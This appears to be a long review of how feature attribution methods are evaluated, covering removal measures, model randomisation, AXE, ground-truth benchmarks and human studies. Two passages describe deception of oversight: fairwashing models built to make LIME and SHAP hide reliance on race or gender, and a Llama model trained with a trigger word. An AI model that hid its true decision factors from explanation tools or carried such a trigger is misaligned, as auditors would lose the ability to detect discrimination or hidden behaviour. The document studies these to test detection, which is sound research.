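If a removal measure defines a good explanation, one could skip the explanation methods and search for the explanation with the best score. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, did this for a language model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They averaged comprehensiveness and sufficiency over all numbers of removed or retained words, and searched for the ranking of words with the largest difference between the two averages.

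The average sentence has 19 words, which can be put in about 10¹⁷ possible orders. Zhou and Shah therefore used beam search, which builds an order one word at a time and keeps only the 100 best beginnings at each step.

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
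| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random order | 0.218 | 0.212 |

The search beat every established method on both measures. Explanations optimised directly for a measure can exploit its quirks. Zhou and Shah found no strong evidence of this, and report that their explanations also did well on average on other measures. But the four other removal measures they define also work by deleting words from sentences. If the model responds oddly to ungrammatical fragments, an explanation that exploits this could do well on all of them.

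No search is necessary for two measures, because leave-one-out is provably optimal for both. The first is whether removing the top word reverses the decision, and the second is how well the scores match the effects of removing each word alone. This exposes a weakness in both measures. In Zhou and Shah's example, "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", removing any one adjective may change nothing because the other two still express praise.

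One can also start from any explanation method and define a measure that ranks it first, such as the distance from that method's own output. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth*, come close to this when they treat estimated Shapley values as the correct answer and score other methods by their deviation. They defend the measure as impartial because LRP scored better than DeepSHAP, a method meant to approximate Shapley values. This shows that DeepSHAP approximates them badly, but it is not a reason to use Shapley values as the standard.

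Rawal and colleagues extend the argument to measures that test how well attributions predict the model's output on random inputs near the original. Han and colleagues showed that LIME, SHAP and the gradient each approximate the model in a different neighbourhood, so the choice of test inputs largely determines which method scores best. A high score is still useful to someone who wants the property the measure calculates, but it can't justify wanting that property.

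### Randomising the model

Another check changes the model instead of the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained parameters with random ones, layer by layer starting from the output, and compared the heatmaps before and after. They also compared heatmaps from a network trained on the correct labels with heatmaps from one trained on random labels. A heatmap that stays the same in both tests cannot depend on what the network has learned. Picard and colleagues recount that the checks exposed methods whose heatmaps depended only on the input image. Such a heatmap may look convincing because it traces object outlines, which people expect to matter.

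Passing the check proves little, since a method that returned new random noise each time would also pass. Failing it can be hard to interpret too. Gradient × input gives a score of zero to any pixel whose value is zero, whatever the network's parameters are. For a white digit on a black background, the heatmaps of a trained and a randomised network therefore share the same empty background and digit-shaped outline. They look alike even if the scores inside the outline have nothing in common. The zeros outside it are correct for a method that compares each pixel with black. Whether a method passes also depends on how one measures the similarity of two heatmaps and how much change one expects.

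Binder and colleagues (2023) described shortcomings of randomising the model from the top layer down, and Hedström and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test. It is still useful for rejecting a method whose output does not depend on the model at all, but it does not help to choose between two methods that both respond to the model.

### AXE and its nearest neighbours

Rawal and colleagues wanted a measure that requires neither a known answer nor artificial inputs. They set out three principles for scoring local explanations:

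- **Local contextualisation:** the best-scoring explanation should be able to change when the input changes.
- **Model relativism:** it should be able to change when the model changes.
- **On-manifold evaluation:** the score should not depend on the model's output for off-distribution inputs.

AXE is based on the idea that important features should allow one to predict the model's output. For each input, it takes the n features with the largest attributions and finds the k cases in the dataset that are most similar in those features alone. It then uses the model's outputs for these neighbours to predict its output for the original input. The AXE score is the share of inputs for which this prediction is right. Because all the neighbours are real cases, the model never has to process an artificial input.

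Rawal and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a model that outputs 1 whenever x₁ is positive and ignores x₂. The data form four clusters, centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). For the input (2, 2), neighbours chosen for their similar x₁ values all have output 1, so an explanation that names x₁ scores about 1. Neighbours chosen for their similar x₂ values come from two clusters with opposite outputs, so an explanation that names x₂ scores about 0.5. Rawal and colleagues compare this score with the prediction gap (PGI), which adds random noise to the top features and measures how much the output changes. With little noise, x₁ stays positive and the gap is 0 for both explanations. With enough noise to push x₁ below 0, many altered inputs fall between the clusters, where there are no data.

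The main experiment tested whether AXE can detect fairwashing, in which someone uses an innocent-looking explanation to hide a model's discrimination. The researchers used an existing attack to build ten models from lending and criminal justice data. Each model based its decisions on race or gender but was designed to make LIME or SHAP report a harmless decoy feature. For all ten models, AXE scored explanations that named the protected attribute higher than those that named a decoy. PGI failed to do this for three models, and PGU, a companion measure that adds noise to the features ranked as unimportant, failed for seven.

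This test suits AXE particularly well because the attack makes the model behave differently on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP create, and AXE uses no artificial inputs. The result is good evidence that AXE resists this kind of deception, but not that it ranks honest explanations correctly.

Correlated features are a more serious problem, because a feature can predict a model's output without the model using it. Suppose a model outputs 1 when x₁ is positive and ignores x₂, and the two features are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9. With many neighbours, an explanation that names x₁ scores 1, and one that names x₂ still scores 0.86. If x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, both score 1. A lender whose model discriminates by race could then name a close stand-in for race and score nearly 1. AXE is true to the data in the sense discussed earlier, even though it predicts the model's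 outputs rather than the real ones.

AXE also ignores the signs of attributions, so it cannot show whether the diabetes patient's BMI counted for or against the diagnosis. In that example, Rawal and colleagues report scores of 1.0 for SHAP, 0.8 for integrated gradients, 0.6 for LIME and 0.4 for the gradient. They used five neighbours, so a difference of 0.2 corresponds to one patient. Scores averaged over a dataset are less sensitive to individual cases, but they need a reference point, because a feature that carries no information can score about 0.8 if the model gives the same output in 80% of cases.

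The ban on artificial inputs is also a limitation, because predicting how a model will behave when an instrument fails requires its output for inputs that have never occurred. The published version of AXE covers only tabular data and models with two possible outputs.

### What does the explanation claim?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that these measures disagree because the requirement of faithfulness is not fully specified. An explanation should describe the model accurately, but a list of features can't be accurate or inaccurate until someone specifies what it claims about the model. In the lending example, {x₁} could mean that the first account is enough to secure most of the score, which is true, or that the score depends on that account, which is false.

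A faithfulness specification completes the requirement by fixing three components: the set of altered inputs to compare with the original, an assessment of which changes in output count in the explanation's favour, and a way to aggregate the assessments into one number. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight existing measures in this form, including the following four.

| Measure | Comparison inputs | Assessment | Aggregation |
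|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Selected features removed | Larger fall in output is better | None (one comparison) |
| Sufficiency | Only selected features kept | Smaller fall in output is better | None (one comparison) |
| Insertion | Top features restored step by step | Higher output is better | Average |
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | Smaller squared prediction error is better | Average |

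Shanklin and colleagues consider two other sources of disagreement. The first is that the measures might be imperfect estimates of the same quantity. Better estimation would then bring them closer together, but no amount of extra computation will make {x₁} and {x₃} change places in the lending example. The second is that researchers might disagree about what faithfulness is. Shanklin and colleagues reject this because all eight measures score an explanation using the model's outputs. That is partly because their framework includes only measures of this type. It leaves out ROAR, and it would leave out a test of whether an explanation matches the model's internal computation. Their account explains the disagreement among removal measures well, but deeper disagreements may exist outside that group.

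They apply the framework to credit denials. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the "principal reasons", and the official interpretation of the rules requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. Nair and colleagues (2022) at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for models too complex to interpret directly. It groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant among these factors. The notice then lists the factors with the largest shares.

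The notice has to explain why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and show the applicant where the application fell short. This purpose helps to settle who the reference applicant should be. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that it should be someone who only just qualified. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows this, but their illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature. The official interpretation supports a reference near the threshold less firmly than the notice's purpose does, because only one of its two sample methods compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The other uses the average of all applicants.

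How explanations should treat interactions remains an open question. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the log-odds by the full 4, more than correcting either listed factor would. If the lender's record of credit use contained an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

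Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies whenever at least one of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear on the notice. The rules do not specify whether a principal reason is the factor with the largest share of responsibility or the one most worth correcting. Listing the two interacting factors as one joint reason would keep them on the notice in both cases, but the applicant would still need to know whether correcting one is enough.

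## What do tests with a known correct answer show?

Instead of relying on removal measures, researchers can construct a case in which they know the correct explanation, or at least part of it. They do this in three main ways:

- They generate the data from a known rule. This fixes which features determine the label, but a model trained on the data need not use the same ones.
- They alter a real dataset so that only a planted feature predicts the label. A model that then predicts well must use that feature.
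- They write the model by hand. They then know the whole function, but if features interact, they still have to decide how to divide the credit.

### Why high accuracy is not enough

Adebayo and colleagues (2020) trained a model on pictures of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. The model was highly accurate on backgrounds alone, so they concluded that a correct heatmap should mark only the background. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) report that a model trained on this dataset can be just as accurate on the animals alone. Such a model may use the animal, the background or both, so its accuracy on backgrounds alone doesn't show that a heatmap marking the animal is wrong.

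Zhou and colleagues therefore remove the original link between images and labels before they plant a new feature. They keep each image's label with probability r and flip it otherwise. They then add a feature, such as a watermark, to every image that now has the positive label. A model that ignores the planted feature has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r), which is 50% when r = 0.5. With 200 test images and r = 0.5, such a model would have less than one chance in 10⁴³ of reaching 95% accuracy.

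A model can also use the absence of a feature. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, the model may use only the top and predict "negative" when the watermark is missing there. Zhou and colleagues therefore count attribution as correct anywhere a planted feature could have appeared in either class.

They expect an almost perfect model's attribution to fall almost entirely inside that region. This is slightly too strict, because accuracy depends on the model's decisions, while attributions usually explain its score. Suppose the score is 4c + z, where c is 1 with a watermark and −1 without, and z is some other property of the image, between −1 and 1. The watermark always determines the score's sign, so the model is never wrong. But when c and z are both 1, z contributes a fifth of the score, so a correct attribution would give the watermark 80%.

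### Planted features in images and text

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 image classifiers with random labels (r = 0.5). Each had to distinguish two easily confused bird species with the help of one planted change: a blurred edge, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of noise or a watermark. Seventy of the classifiers exceeded 95% accuracy. The study compared five attribution methods: SHAP, LIME, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, which builds a heatmap from a network's internal activations. The region where the change could appear covered 40% of the image on average, so evenly spread attribution would put 40% there. SHAP performed best, putting 69% of its attribution in that region.

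Results depended heavily on the type of change. The heatmaps generally marked a watermark's presence better than its absence, although absence was the model's only evidence for the negative class. A model had to rely more on the planted change as its accuracy rose during training, but only SHAP's attribution to watermarks rose consistently. SHAP also gave less attribution to watermarks in smaller type, although people who use heatmaps to find faults need the most help finding small ones.

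For text, Zhou and colleagues gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A classifier with an attention mechanism was over 97% accurate, so it must have relied on the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. In another version, only the articles in the first half of each review matched the label. Over 11 training runs, those articles received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points, so the apparent explanation depended largely on the run.

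Attention applies to the network's internal state at each word, which already includes information from neighbouring words. The network may therefore have detected an article through the word next to it. This would explain how it could be accurate while giving articles so little attention, but it also means that attention weights are a poor guide to which words matter.

Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, which select some of the words in a text and classify it from those alone. In the simpler test, most of these models selected the articles almost perfectly. When only half of the articles mattered, some models also selected articles from the other half, so a reader could think those words influenced the result.

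### Networks written by hand

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses small handcrafted neural networks that each isolate a single kind of behaviour, much as a unit test checks a single piece of code. The table gives each method's mean squared error against the benchmark's ground truth. "Shapley sampling" estimates Shapley values by adding features in random orders.

| Method | Weighted sum | One feature cancels another | One feature sets another's weight | Logical OR |
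|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 3.287 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.352 |
| LIME | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 |

All five methods attribute the weighted sum correctly. The other columns involve interactions, where knowing the function does not determine the attribution. Suppose a category c sets the weight of a number x, which is 1 when c = 0 and 3 when c = 1. At x = 1 and c = 1, the output is 3. Lee and colleagues compute the ground truth by first setting x to 0, which lowers the output to 0, and then setting c to 0, which changes nothing. This gives 3 to x and 0 to c. In the opposite order, x would get 1 and c would get 2. The Shapley value averages the two orders and gives (2, 1), which counts as an error against this ground truth.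 This probably explains much of Shapley sampling's 0.073.

For cancelling features, the benchmark uses the opposite order. If x would add 1 to the output and c cancels it, removing c first gives a ground truth of 1 for x and −1 for c. The Shapley values are ½ and −½. Gradient × input and integrated gradients give both features 0, because the cancellation switches off the part of the network that processes them. For logical OR, the ground truth divides the credit equally among the true inputs. The benchmark therefore treats interactions in three ways, each of which favours different methods.

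The gap between Shapley sampling and KernelSHAP needs another explanation, because both estimate Shapley values. It seems more likely that KernelSHAP used too few samples. Lee and colleagues suggest instead that KernelSHAP does worse because it fits a linear model to a non-linear network, but with enough samples its weighted regression returns the exact Shapley values even for a non-linear network.

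One test revealed a bug in Captum, a widely used software library. In this test, some features add the same amount to the score of every class, so they cannot affect the predicted probabilities and should get no attribution. DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a baseline input, had an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues found that Captum applied one of DeepLIFT's steps to the wrong outputs. When they corrected this, the error fell to 0.

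Lee and colleagues also trained a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. For the version that did this most reliably, leave-one-out put 100% of its attribution on the trigger word, compared with 67% for Shapley sampling, 37% for LIME, 14% for KernelSHAP and 4% for integrated gradients. They suggest that integrated gradients does badly on text because its path runs through points between words, which don't correspond to any real input.

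### Data from a known rule

In *OpenXAI*, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) generate data in well-separated clusters. In each cluster, a random selection of the 20 features determines the label. They prove that, if the features are independent, the most accurate possible model must use the same features as the rule that sets the labels. But their neural network was right in only 90% of test cases and their logistic regression in 82%. Logistic regression cannot match the rule, because it has one set of weights for all inputs and the relevant features change from cluster to cluster.

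Agarwal and colleagues report results using another ground truth, the coefficients of the logistic regression. On home equity loan applications, they measured how often each method put a pair of features in the same order as the coefficients did. The gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients scored 100%, LIME 92%, and SHAP and gradient × input 60%. Random feature scores would match the coefficients' order half the time.

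The perfect scores follow from the definitions, since the gradient of a logistic regression is its coefficients times a positive number. SHAP and gradient × input also use each feature's value. For 2x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 5), with a baseline of 0, the coefficients (2, 1) rank x₁ first and the contributions (2, 5) rank x₂ first. Both rankings are valid, but OpenXAI counts only the first as correct. It also omits the step in which integrated gradients multiplies each average slope by the feature's distance from the baseline. With that step, integrated gradients would also have given (2, 5).

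In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) tested attribution methods on three classification tasks, each with 20 features and three classes. Each task has a rule that calculates a score for every class, adds noise and picks the class with the highest score. In the linear task, the scores are weighted sums of five features. The sparse task has scores such as sin(x₀) + x₁², and the interaction task has scores such as x₀x₁ + x₂. The ground-truth attribution for each feature is the slope of the winning class's score with respect to that feature, multiplied by the feature's distance from its average. Katakam trained a network on each task and measured the rank correlation between each method's attributions and the ground truth, averaged over four repetitions.

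| Method | Linear | Sparse | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 |
| Gradient × input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 |
| Highest possible with no tied scores | 0.76 | 0.52–0.62 | 0.62–0.70 |

The result in the last row is due to the number of irrelevant features, which all score zero in the ground truth. A method that gives them even slightly different scores cannot reach a correlation of 1, so the best methods perform better than their correlations suggest.

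AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, did best on this measure in all three tasks and put the smallest share of attribution on irrelevant features. LIME came second on the linear task, where its linear approximation fits well, and last on the other two. No method did best on every measure. LIME was slightly better than AGOP-IxG at finding the top features in the linear task, and SHAP led by 0.001 in the sparse one. When Katakam applied ROAR (remove and retrain) to two real datasets, all five methods scored within 0.01 of one another, and AGOP-IxG came last on one dataset and third on the other.

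AGOP-IxG modifies gradient × input by multiplying the gradient by a matrix that summarises the network's gradients over the training data. This strengthens directions in which the output often varies and removes those in which it barely varies. It can also exaggerate differences between slopes. For x₁² + ½x₂² at (1, 1), the slopes are 2 and 1, but if the features are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the method turns them into 8 and 1. Shrinking small slopes relative to large ones helps keep attribution away from irrelevant features, whether or not the network uses them.

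### What generated the data, or what the model computes?

Katakam's ground truth describes the rule, but a network can predict every label correctly without computing that rule. Suppose the rule scores class A as x₁ and class B as x₂, while a network scores them as x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁. Both always pick the same class. When x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the rule's score for A depends only on x₁, but x₂ accounts for a third of the attribution for the network's score, by absolute value. An accurate explanation of the network would therefore score lower against the ground truth because it includes x₂.

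Katakam's networks also matched every training label, including those that noise had changed. They must have memorised these exceptions, possibly using irrelevant features. If they did use such features, a method that filters them out scores better against the rule but describes the network less accurately.

Agarwal and colleagues raise the same problem for correlated features. If the label depends on A and B, which correlate with C and D, an accurate model may use only C and D. An explanation that correctly names C and D then fails a test based on the data, where the correct answer is A and B. In a simple case, the label depends on x₁, x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, and the trained model is f = x₂. The table gives the mean squared errors at the input (1, 1) when both features average 0.

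| Explanation | Error if the truth is the rule, (1, 0) | Error if the truth is the model, (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley values, (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional Shapley values, (½, ½) | ¼ | ¼ |
| All credit to x₁, (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |

The suppressor simulations described earlier test explanations against the features that are related to the target. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) instead tests them against all features that influence the model, including spurious ones. It extends a method that Hesse and colleagues developed for artificial pictures of birds assembled from parts such as beaks and wings. The method removes a part and records how much the model's output changes, which is leave-one-out applied to whole parts.

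Because the pictures are artificial, researchers can remove the wings without leaving a grey patch or guessing what was behind them. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues apply the idea to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and report significant limitations in nine widely used explanation methods.

A correct answer based on the model can still favour some methods over others. For the applicant with two savings accounts, leave-one-out gives (0, 0), so the Shapley values (½, ½) count as wrong. A method can score lower because it divides credit differently, even if it is not wrong about the model.

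The two kinds of truth are also easy to confuse. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues raised r so that the birds became informative again. They used Shapley values to divide a perfect classifier's accuracy between the planted feature and the rest of the image. Accuracy is ½ with no information, 1 with the planted feature alone and at most r with the rest alone, so the planted feature should get at least 1.5 − r of the credit, which is 70% at r = 0.8 and 50% at r = 1. But at r = 1, a perfect classifier can recognise the birds and ignore a planted watermark, so the watermark may deserve no credit. The formula still gives it half because the watermark reveals the label, whether or not the model uses it.

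A test of whether an explanation method describes a model faithfully should take its correct answer from the model itself. If the answer comes from the rule used to generate the data, the test also measures whether the model learned that rule. This combined test is useful to someone like the biologist looking for informative genes, but a low score doesn't show whether the model or the explanation method was at fault.

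### Does any method win everywhere?

SHAP was the best method in Zhou and colleagues' image tests and the best established method on Katakam's two non-linear tasks, but it scored only 60% in OpenXAI. Integrated gradients had a perfect score in OpenXAI but came last in the trigger-word test. Much of this disagreement comes from what each benchmark counts as correct. OpenXAI favors methods that report slopes, while Katakam's ground truth favors methods that report slopes multiplied by feature values.

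The name "SHAP" also covers several estimators. Zhou and colleagues used one based on gradients, OpenXAI used KernelSHAP, and Katakam used one designed for neural networks. The choice of estimator can greatly affect the results, as shown by the errors of 0.055 and 0.470 for cancelling features.

Interactions between features separate the methods more reliably than anything else in these tests. The methods in XAI-Units made no errors on weighted sums. In Katakam's benchmark, LIME's rank correlation fell from 0.696 on the linear task to 0.230 with interactions. SHAP and AGOP-IxG also did worse, though part of every method's drop occurs because the highest achievable score is lower with interactions.

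Correlated features are largely missing from these benchmarks, although they cause some of the worst disagreements. OpenXAI makes features independent by default because its proof requires independence. Zhou and colleagues' experiment with r comes closest to testing correlation, since the bird and the planted feature share more information as r rises. SHAP's attribution to the watermark fell with higher r, as expected if the models came to rely more on the birds, but no method showed this trend for the other planted changes.

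### Are the tests too simple?

A watermark or a weighted sum is much simpler than what a large network learns from real data. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that methods may perform differently on real networks, but argue that only a synthetic model is certain to behave as intended and that their tests represent situations that real models face. For example, a normal temperature usually suggests that a patient is at low risk, but not if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. There is little reason to trust a method with thousands of features if it cannot handle this case with two.

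This reply is convincing when a method's attributions are inconsistent with the function being explained. For example, Captum's version of DeepLIFT gave large attributions to features that could not affect the output, and a more complicated network would not have corrected the error.

Other failures come from how the simple model is built. When one feature cancelled another, integrated gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-written network but only 0.060 on a trained one. Lee and colleagues suspect that trained networks spread the cancellation over many units, so the gradient is less likely to vanish. Rejecting the method because of its error on the hand-written network would therefore have been premature.

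Passing a simple test guarantees even less, as LIME's results on Katakam's tasks show. Zhou and colleagues recommend that before explaining a real model, developers train models that are certain to use a known feature and check that the chosen method finds it. Developers can add the feature to their own data, which brings the test closer to the intended use. But they still have to guess what kind of feature the real model might rely on, and a method that finds a watermark may miss a change in colour.

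## Do better-scoring explanations help people understand the model?

A test with a known answer can show that an explanation is right about a model, but not that people learn anything from it. Asking people whether they understood the model or would trust it is an unreliable way to find out. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes an experiment in which 50 people used heatmaps to judge which of two properties of a picture mattered more to a classifier. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

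Forward simulation tests how well people understand the model instead of asking their opinion of the explanations. Participants study some of the model's outputs together with explanations, then predict its output for other inputs, so an explanation that they merely like doesn't raise their score. The right answer is whatever the model outputs, even when the model is wrong. For example, if a classifier calls any animal on snow a wolf, a participant who has understood it will answer "wolf" for a husky on snow.

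Participants can do well on this test without understanding the model if the explanation gives away the answer. Suppose a method marked the left edge of every picture that the model labels "wolf" and the right edge of every other picture. Participants who saw these marks could predict every label without learning what the model responds to. Researchers can prevent this by hiding explanations during the test, or by making sure the explanation has no relationship to the label.

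### Where heatmaps helped and where they failed

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, hid the explanations during the test. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks. Each participant worked on one of three tasks:

- **Huskies and wolves.** The classifier relied on the background. The researchers chose pictures so that it was wrong about half of them, which meant that participants who simply recognised the animals would predict it no better than chance.
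- **Leaves.** The classifier distinguished two plant families that people cannot tell apart by leaf shape, so participants had to learn from details such as the veins.
- **Kit foxes and red foxes.** The pictures came from ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, and the classifier was again wrong about half of them.

In each of three rounds, participants saw five pictures with the classifier's labels and heatmaps, then predicted its labels for seven new pictures. One comparison group saw no heatmaps. Another saw maps of the eye-catching parts of each picture, which did not depend on the classifier. The utility score is a group's accuracy divided by that of the group without heatmaps, averaged over the three rounds, so a score above 1 means the heatmaps helped. Occlusion applies leave-one-out to patches of the picture.

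| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

By the last round of the husky task, participants with Grad-CAM heatmaps correctly predicted 84% of the labels, compared with 63% for those without heatmaps. Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad gave a statistically significant benefit on this task. The gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave one on the leaf task, and no heatmap helped on the fox task.

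Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show which parts of an image the classifier uses but not what it detects there. For example, a heatmap can mark an animal's ears without showing whether their pointed shape matters. To test this, the researchers measured how similar the marked regions of the two classes looked, and found that heatmaps were less useful when the regions were more similar. This result supports their explanation, but with only three tasks, many other differences between the fox task and the other two could also explain it. The classifier's mistakes about foxes may, for instance, follow no rule that anyone could learn from 15 pictures.

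Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) also had mixed results in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. LRP heatmaps helped participants notice some of the features that a network responded to, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images.

### Do computed scores pick out the useful heatmaps?

Colin and colleagues found at most a weak relationship between a method's usefulness and its deletion score, a measure of faithfulness, and methods with better scores seemed to be less useful. In both tasks where heatmaps helped, the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. However, each task compared only six methods, and Picard and colleagues showed that deletion scores depend heavily on the baseline. The result is evidence against using the deletion score to predict usefulness, but it doesn't show that people learn as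 much from unfaithful heatmaps as from faithful ones.

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared people's opinions and predictions with computed scores for the same heatmaps. They analysed the answers of 166 graduates in information technology, each of whom saw heatmaps from Grad-CAM, LIME or guided backpropagation for 12 ImageNet classes. For each class, participants estimated how often the classifier was right and predicted which of six further pictures it would label correctly.

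The three kinds of evaluation gave different results. Ratings of trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between methods. Participants given Grad-CAM explanations estimated the classifier's accuracy best, with an average error of 18 percentage points, compared with 20 for guided backpropagation and 21 for LIME. But guided backpropagation did best on four of the seven computed scores, including deletion.

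Some of Grad-CAM's advantage may come from how the heatmaps were displayed. Grad-CAM's colours lay over a clearly visible photograph, while the photograph was faint under LIME's heatmaps and missing from guided backpropagation's. However, every participant could also see the original picture above the heatmap. Every group had heatmaps, so the experiment can't show whether any of them helped more than having none.

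Kares and colleagues suggest that guided backpropagation may be the better choice for regulatory audits and safety-critical uses, where faithfulness matters most, though they call the evidence inconclusive. There is good reason to doubt this. In the X-ray experiment described earlier, guided backpropagation gave very similar heatmaps for a model that relied on a hospital tag and one that did not. It also came last of the three methods on insertion, another measure of faithfulness.

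They also checked, for each method, whether participants judged the classifier more accurately on classes whose heatmaps scored better. Of the 21 relationships they tested, 12 were statistically significant, five in the expected direction and seven in the opposite one. Each relationship was calculated from only 12 classes, so a few unusual classes could have produced it.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, found correlations of only −0.12 to 0.22 between three computed scores and people's accuracy. These correlations are weak evidence about faithfulness, because the scores measured how well a heatmap overlapped with a box that someone had drawn around the object. A heatmap that correctly showed a classifier relying on snow outside the box would score badly. Participants saw the classifier's label and judged whether it was right, so the task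 did not test forward simulation. The correlations cover only pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly, so participants were accurate whenever they accepted the label.

The study is more informative about which explanations help people catch a classifier's mistakes. On a mix of correctly and incorrectly labelled ImageNet pictures, participants who saw only the classifier's confidence were right 72.4% of the time. Adding a Grad-CAM heatmap gave 72.6%, and adding a heatmap that marked the main object without using the classifier gave 72.1%. Showing the three most similar training pictures with the predicted label, instead of a heatmap, raised accuracy to 76.1%. But on dog breeds, which few participants knew well, the training pictures lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 57.2%. A review of such experiments, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), likewise found that other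 kinds of explanation usually outperformed heatmaps.

### Varying only the correctness

The heatmaps in these experiments differed in sharpness and detail as well as faithfulness, so it is hard to tell what made some more useful than others. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the heatmaps' appearance the same and changed only their correctness.

To do this, they simulated both the data and the classifier. They made each 200-point curve by adding a peak (class A) or a valley (class B), 30 points wide and at a random position, to a randomly wandering line. The simulated classifier always assigned the matching class. Because the line had its own peaks and valleys, participants needed a heatmap to know which one determined the class. A fully correct heatmap showed where the added peak or valley was but not which class it belonged to, so participants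 could see the heatmap during the test without being given the answer.

The researchers made heatmaps less correct by shifting them sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted region overlapped with the true one. Each of the 200 participants saw heatmaps at only one level of correctness. They predicted the AI's classification of 20 curves with feedback, then of another 20 without. They also described the pattern they thought the AI was using.

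| Correctness of heatmap | Mean accuracy without feedback | Difference from 100%, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | – | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | −6.6 (−14.8 to 1.7) | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | −14.6 (−22.2 to −7.0) | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | −16.5 (−24.0 to −9.0) | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. The data are compatible with no loss, but also with a loss of more than 10 points, the limit Baer and colleagues had set for a negligible difference, so we can't conclude that 85% is good enough.

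Participants' accuracy hardly fell between the 70% and 55% conditions, which Baer and colleagues interpret as a sign of a threshold. A simpler explanation is that accuracy declines steadily until participants are guessing, which would produce much the same results. Guessing gives 50%, so a group that averages 54.4% has almost no room to get worse. Baer and colleagues' test ruled out a further loss of 10 points, but such a loss would have taken participants well below chance.

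Even fully correct heatmaps helped only some people. With these heatmaps, 23 of 51 participants correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 classifications, while many others scored close to chance. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody correctly predicted more than 15.

Some participants predicted well without being able to state the rule. Of the 23 who did well with correct heatmaps, 12 named the peaks and valleys, nine described a different pattern and two described none. Luck is unlikely, since a guesser has only a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more right. The other 11 may have learned to recognise the shapes without finding words for them, or they may have followed another rule that usually gives the same answer. Forward simulation can't distinguish between these possibilities.

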